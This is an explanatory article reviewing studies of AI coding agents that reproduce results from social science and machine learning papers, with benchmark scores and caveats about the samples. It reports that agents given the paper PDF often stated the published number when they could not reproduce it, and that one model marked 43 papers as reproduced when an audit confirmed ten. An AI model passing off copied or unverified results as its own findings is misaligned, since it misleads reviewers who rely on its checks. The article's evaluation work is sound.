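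At least one attempt matched the target for each of the ten social science papers, including the two that the institute had judged less than perfect. The institute may have had trouble with other results in those two papers, and checking a single number would miss such problems.

### How far can we generalise from the experiment?

The five evaluators were co-authors of the study, and they knew when they had an agent's help. They could have unintentionally worked a little faster in the assisted sessions. The team published the session logs, so others can look for signs of this.

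The sample wasn't typical either, since award-winning machine learning papers may have better code and documentation than most. Nadgir and colleagues also kept several of CORE-Bench's filters. Every paper used Python or R, had a clearly defined result and was expected to need less than 45 minutes of computing. The data and any trained models had to be available for direct download. The experiment shows that an agent can save time on papers that meet these conditions, but it doesn't test papers where something has been left out or the analysis takes days.

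### Social science code as its authors left it

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tests agents on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers removed identifying details from the code and data but otherwise left them unchanged, so the agents had to deal with missing packages and with file paths from the original authors' computers. Some of the code was in Stata, a commercial statistics program that CORE-Bench excludes.

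The benchmark has 221 tasks, about four per paper. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Claude Code got past every setup problem, but it gave at least one wrong answer on more than a fifth of the papers. This is about what we should expect from its accuracy on individual tasks. If it had a 93.4% chance of getting each of four tasks right and its mistakes were independent, it would get at least one wrong about 24% of the time.

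The result for Codex is more surprising, because the same model in the same scaffold solved 38 of 39 tasks on CORE-Bench v1.1. Here it often failed because it couldn't install R packages or correct file paths, the kinds of problems that agents usually solved on v1.1. Stata can't explain most of the difference, since Codex fully reproduced only 41.7% of the papers that used R.

Some of the difference may come from the test conditions. The agents couldn't search the web or open folders outside their working area, while agents on v1.1 had full access to both. A different version of Codex CLI could also affect the scores, as it did for GPT-5.1. Running the same version on both benchmarks with the same permissions would show how much of the drop comes from the papers themselves.

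These papers were not a random sample of published code either. Except in ten tasks, the researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs. The 78% is therefore the share of manually reproduced papers that an agent also reproduced, not an estimate of how much social science is reproducible.

Unlike CORE-Bench's tasks, the other ten can't be completed with the files provided, and the correct answer is to say so. Both agents recognised this for all ten in every run. But when the researchers also gave them the paper as a PDF, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to report the number in the paper instead of saying they couldn't reproduce it.

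This is worrying for anyone who wants an agent to check a paper, since a reviewer would naturally give the agent the paper to read. The agents in the randomised experiment also had the PDF, but their prompt told them to get the result only by running the code, which may have reduced the problem.

Claude Code evidently doesn't need a paper to be in its training data to reproduce the results. It solved 96.2% of tasks from papers published after its training data ended and 93.3% of those from earlier papers.

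### Machine learning papers that nobody had tested first

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They checked which files each paper's authors had released but didn't require anyone to have run the code successfully. For each paper, they chose the least demanding experiment that would still support its main claim and gave the agent up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor.

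They tested four models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Each attempted every paper once, using the same simple scaffold. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and output files to see whether the agent had obtained the published result. Its decisions agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on papers that came with code, data and trained models, reproducing 14 of 34 (41%). When it had to train the model itself, it reproduced 9 of 33 (27%). The remaining 33 papers came with no code, so the agents had to write it, which is a different task from the one in CORE-Bench. The best agent succeeded on 15% of these papers.

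The 41% is not directly comparable with the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench v1.1. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so they tested none of the models that did best on CORE-Bench. The choice of scaffold may also have lowered the scores, since GPT-5.4's score on v1.1 varied by 44 points between scaffolds. Running a top CORE-Bench agent on the same 34 papers would be a much better test.

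Success was also harder to achieve, because agents had to match the number in the paper instead of the output of a previous run. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the accepted range. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so some of these differences may come from random variation, different hardware or errors in the papers. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

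Setup wasn't the main reason for failure. The researchers attributed failures in 24 of the 400 attempts to problems building software or installing dependencies, and MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 11 of those. Several of its failures occurred because packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's ARM processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem and, on one paper, solved it by building the package from source.

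More often, agents ran the wrong experiment, tested the wrong released model or dataset, or rewrote a method without checking it against the paper. CORE-Bench makes the first two mistakes less likely because its prompt describes how to run the code.

Agents had particular difficulty with long experiments. Only one of the 48 attempts at papers with a 96-hour allowance succeeded, and the agents used just 6.2% of the available time, so they didn't fail because time ran out. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that these papers are more complicated and more often require training a model from scratch. If they are right, CORE-Bench's 45-minute limit excludes harder tasks as well as longer ones.

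The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 marked 43 papers as reproduced, but the audit confirmed only ten reproductions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 19 as reproduced, and the audit confirmed 27. A benchmark's grader can catch such mistakes, but someone using an agent on an ordinary paper would have to check the work themselves.

### Has the promised large-scale test happened?

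In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor promised a large-scale test that he hoped could eventually show how reproducibility differs between fields and changes over time. The team did not appear to have published results from it by early October 2026, and the experiment on 20 papers is much too small to compare fields.

Salunkhe and colleagues cite a larger effort, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, whose organisers describe reproducing 2,200 papers from another major machine learning conference. The organisers used a language model to judge the agents' logbooks and told it not to trust the agents' own assessments. Whenever an agent claimed to have shown that a paper's result was false, the organisers checked the claim again.
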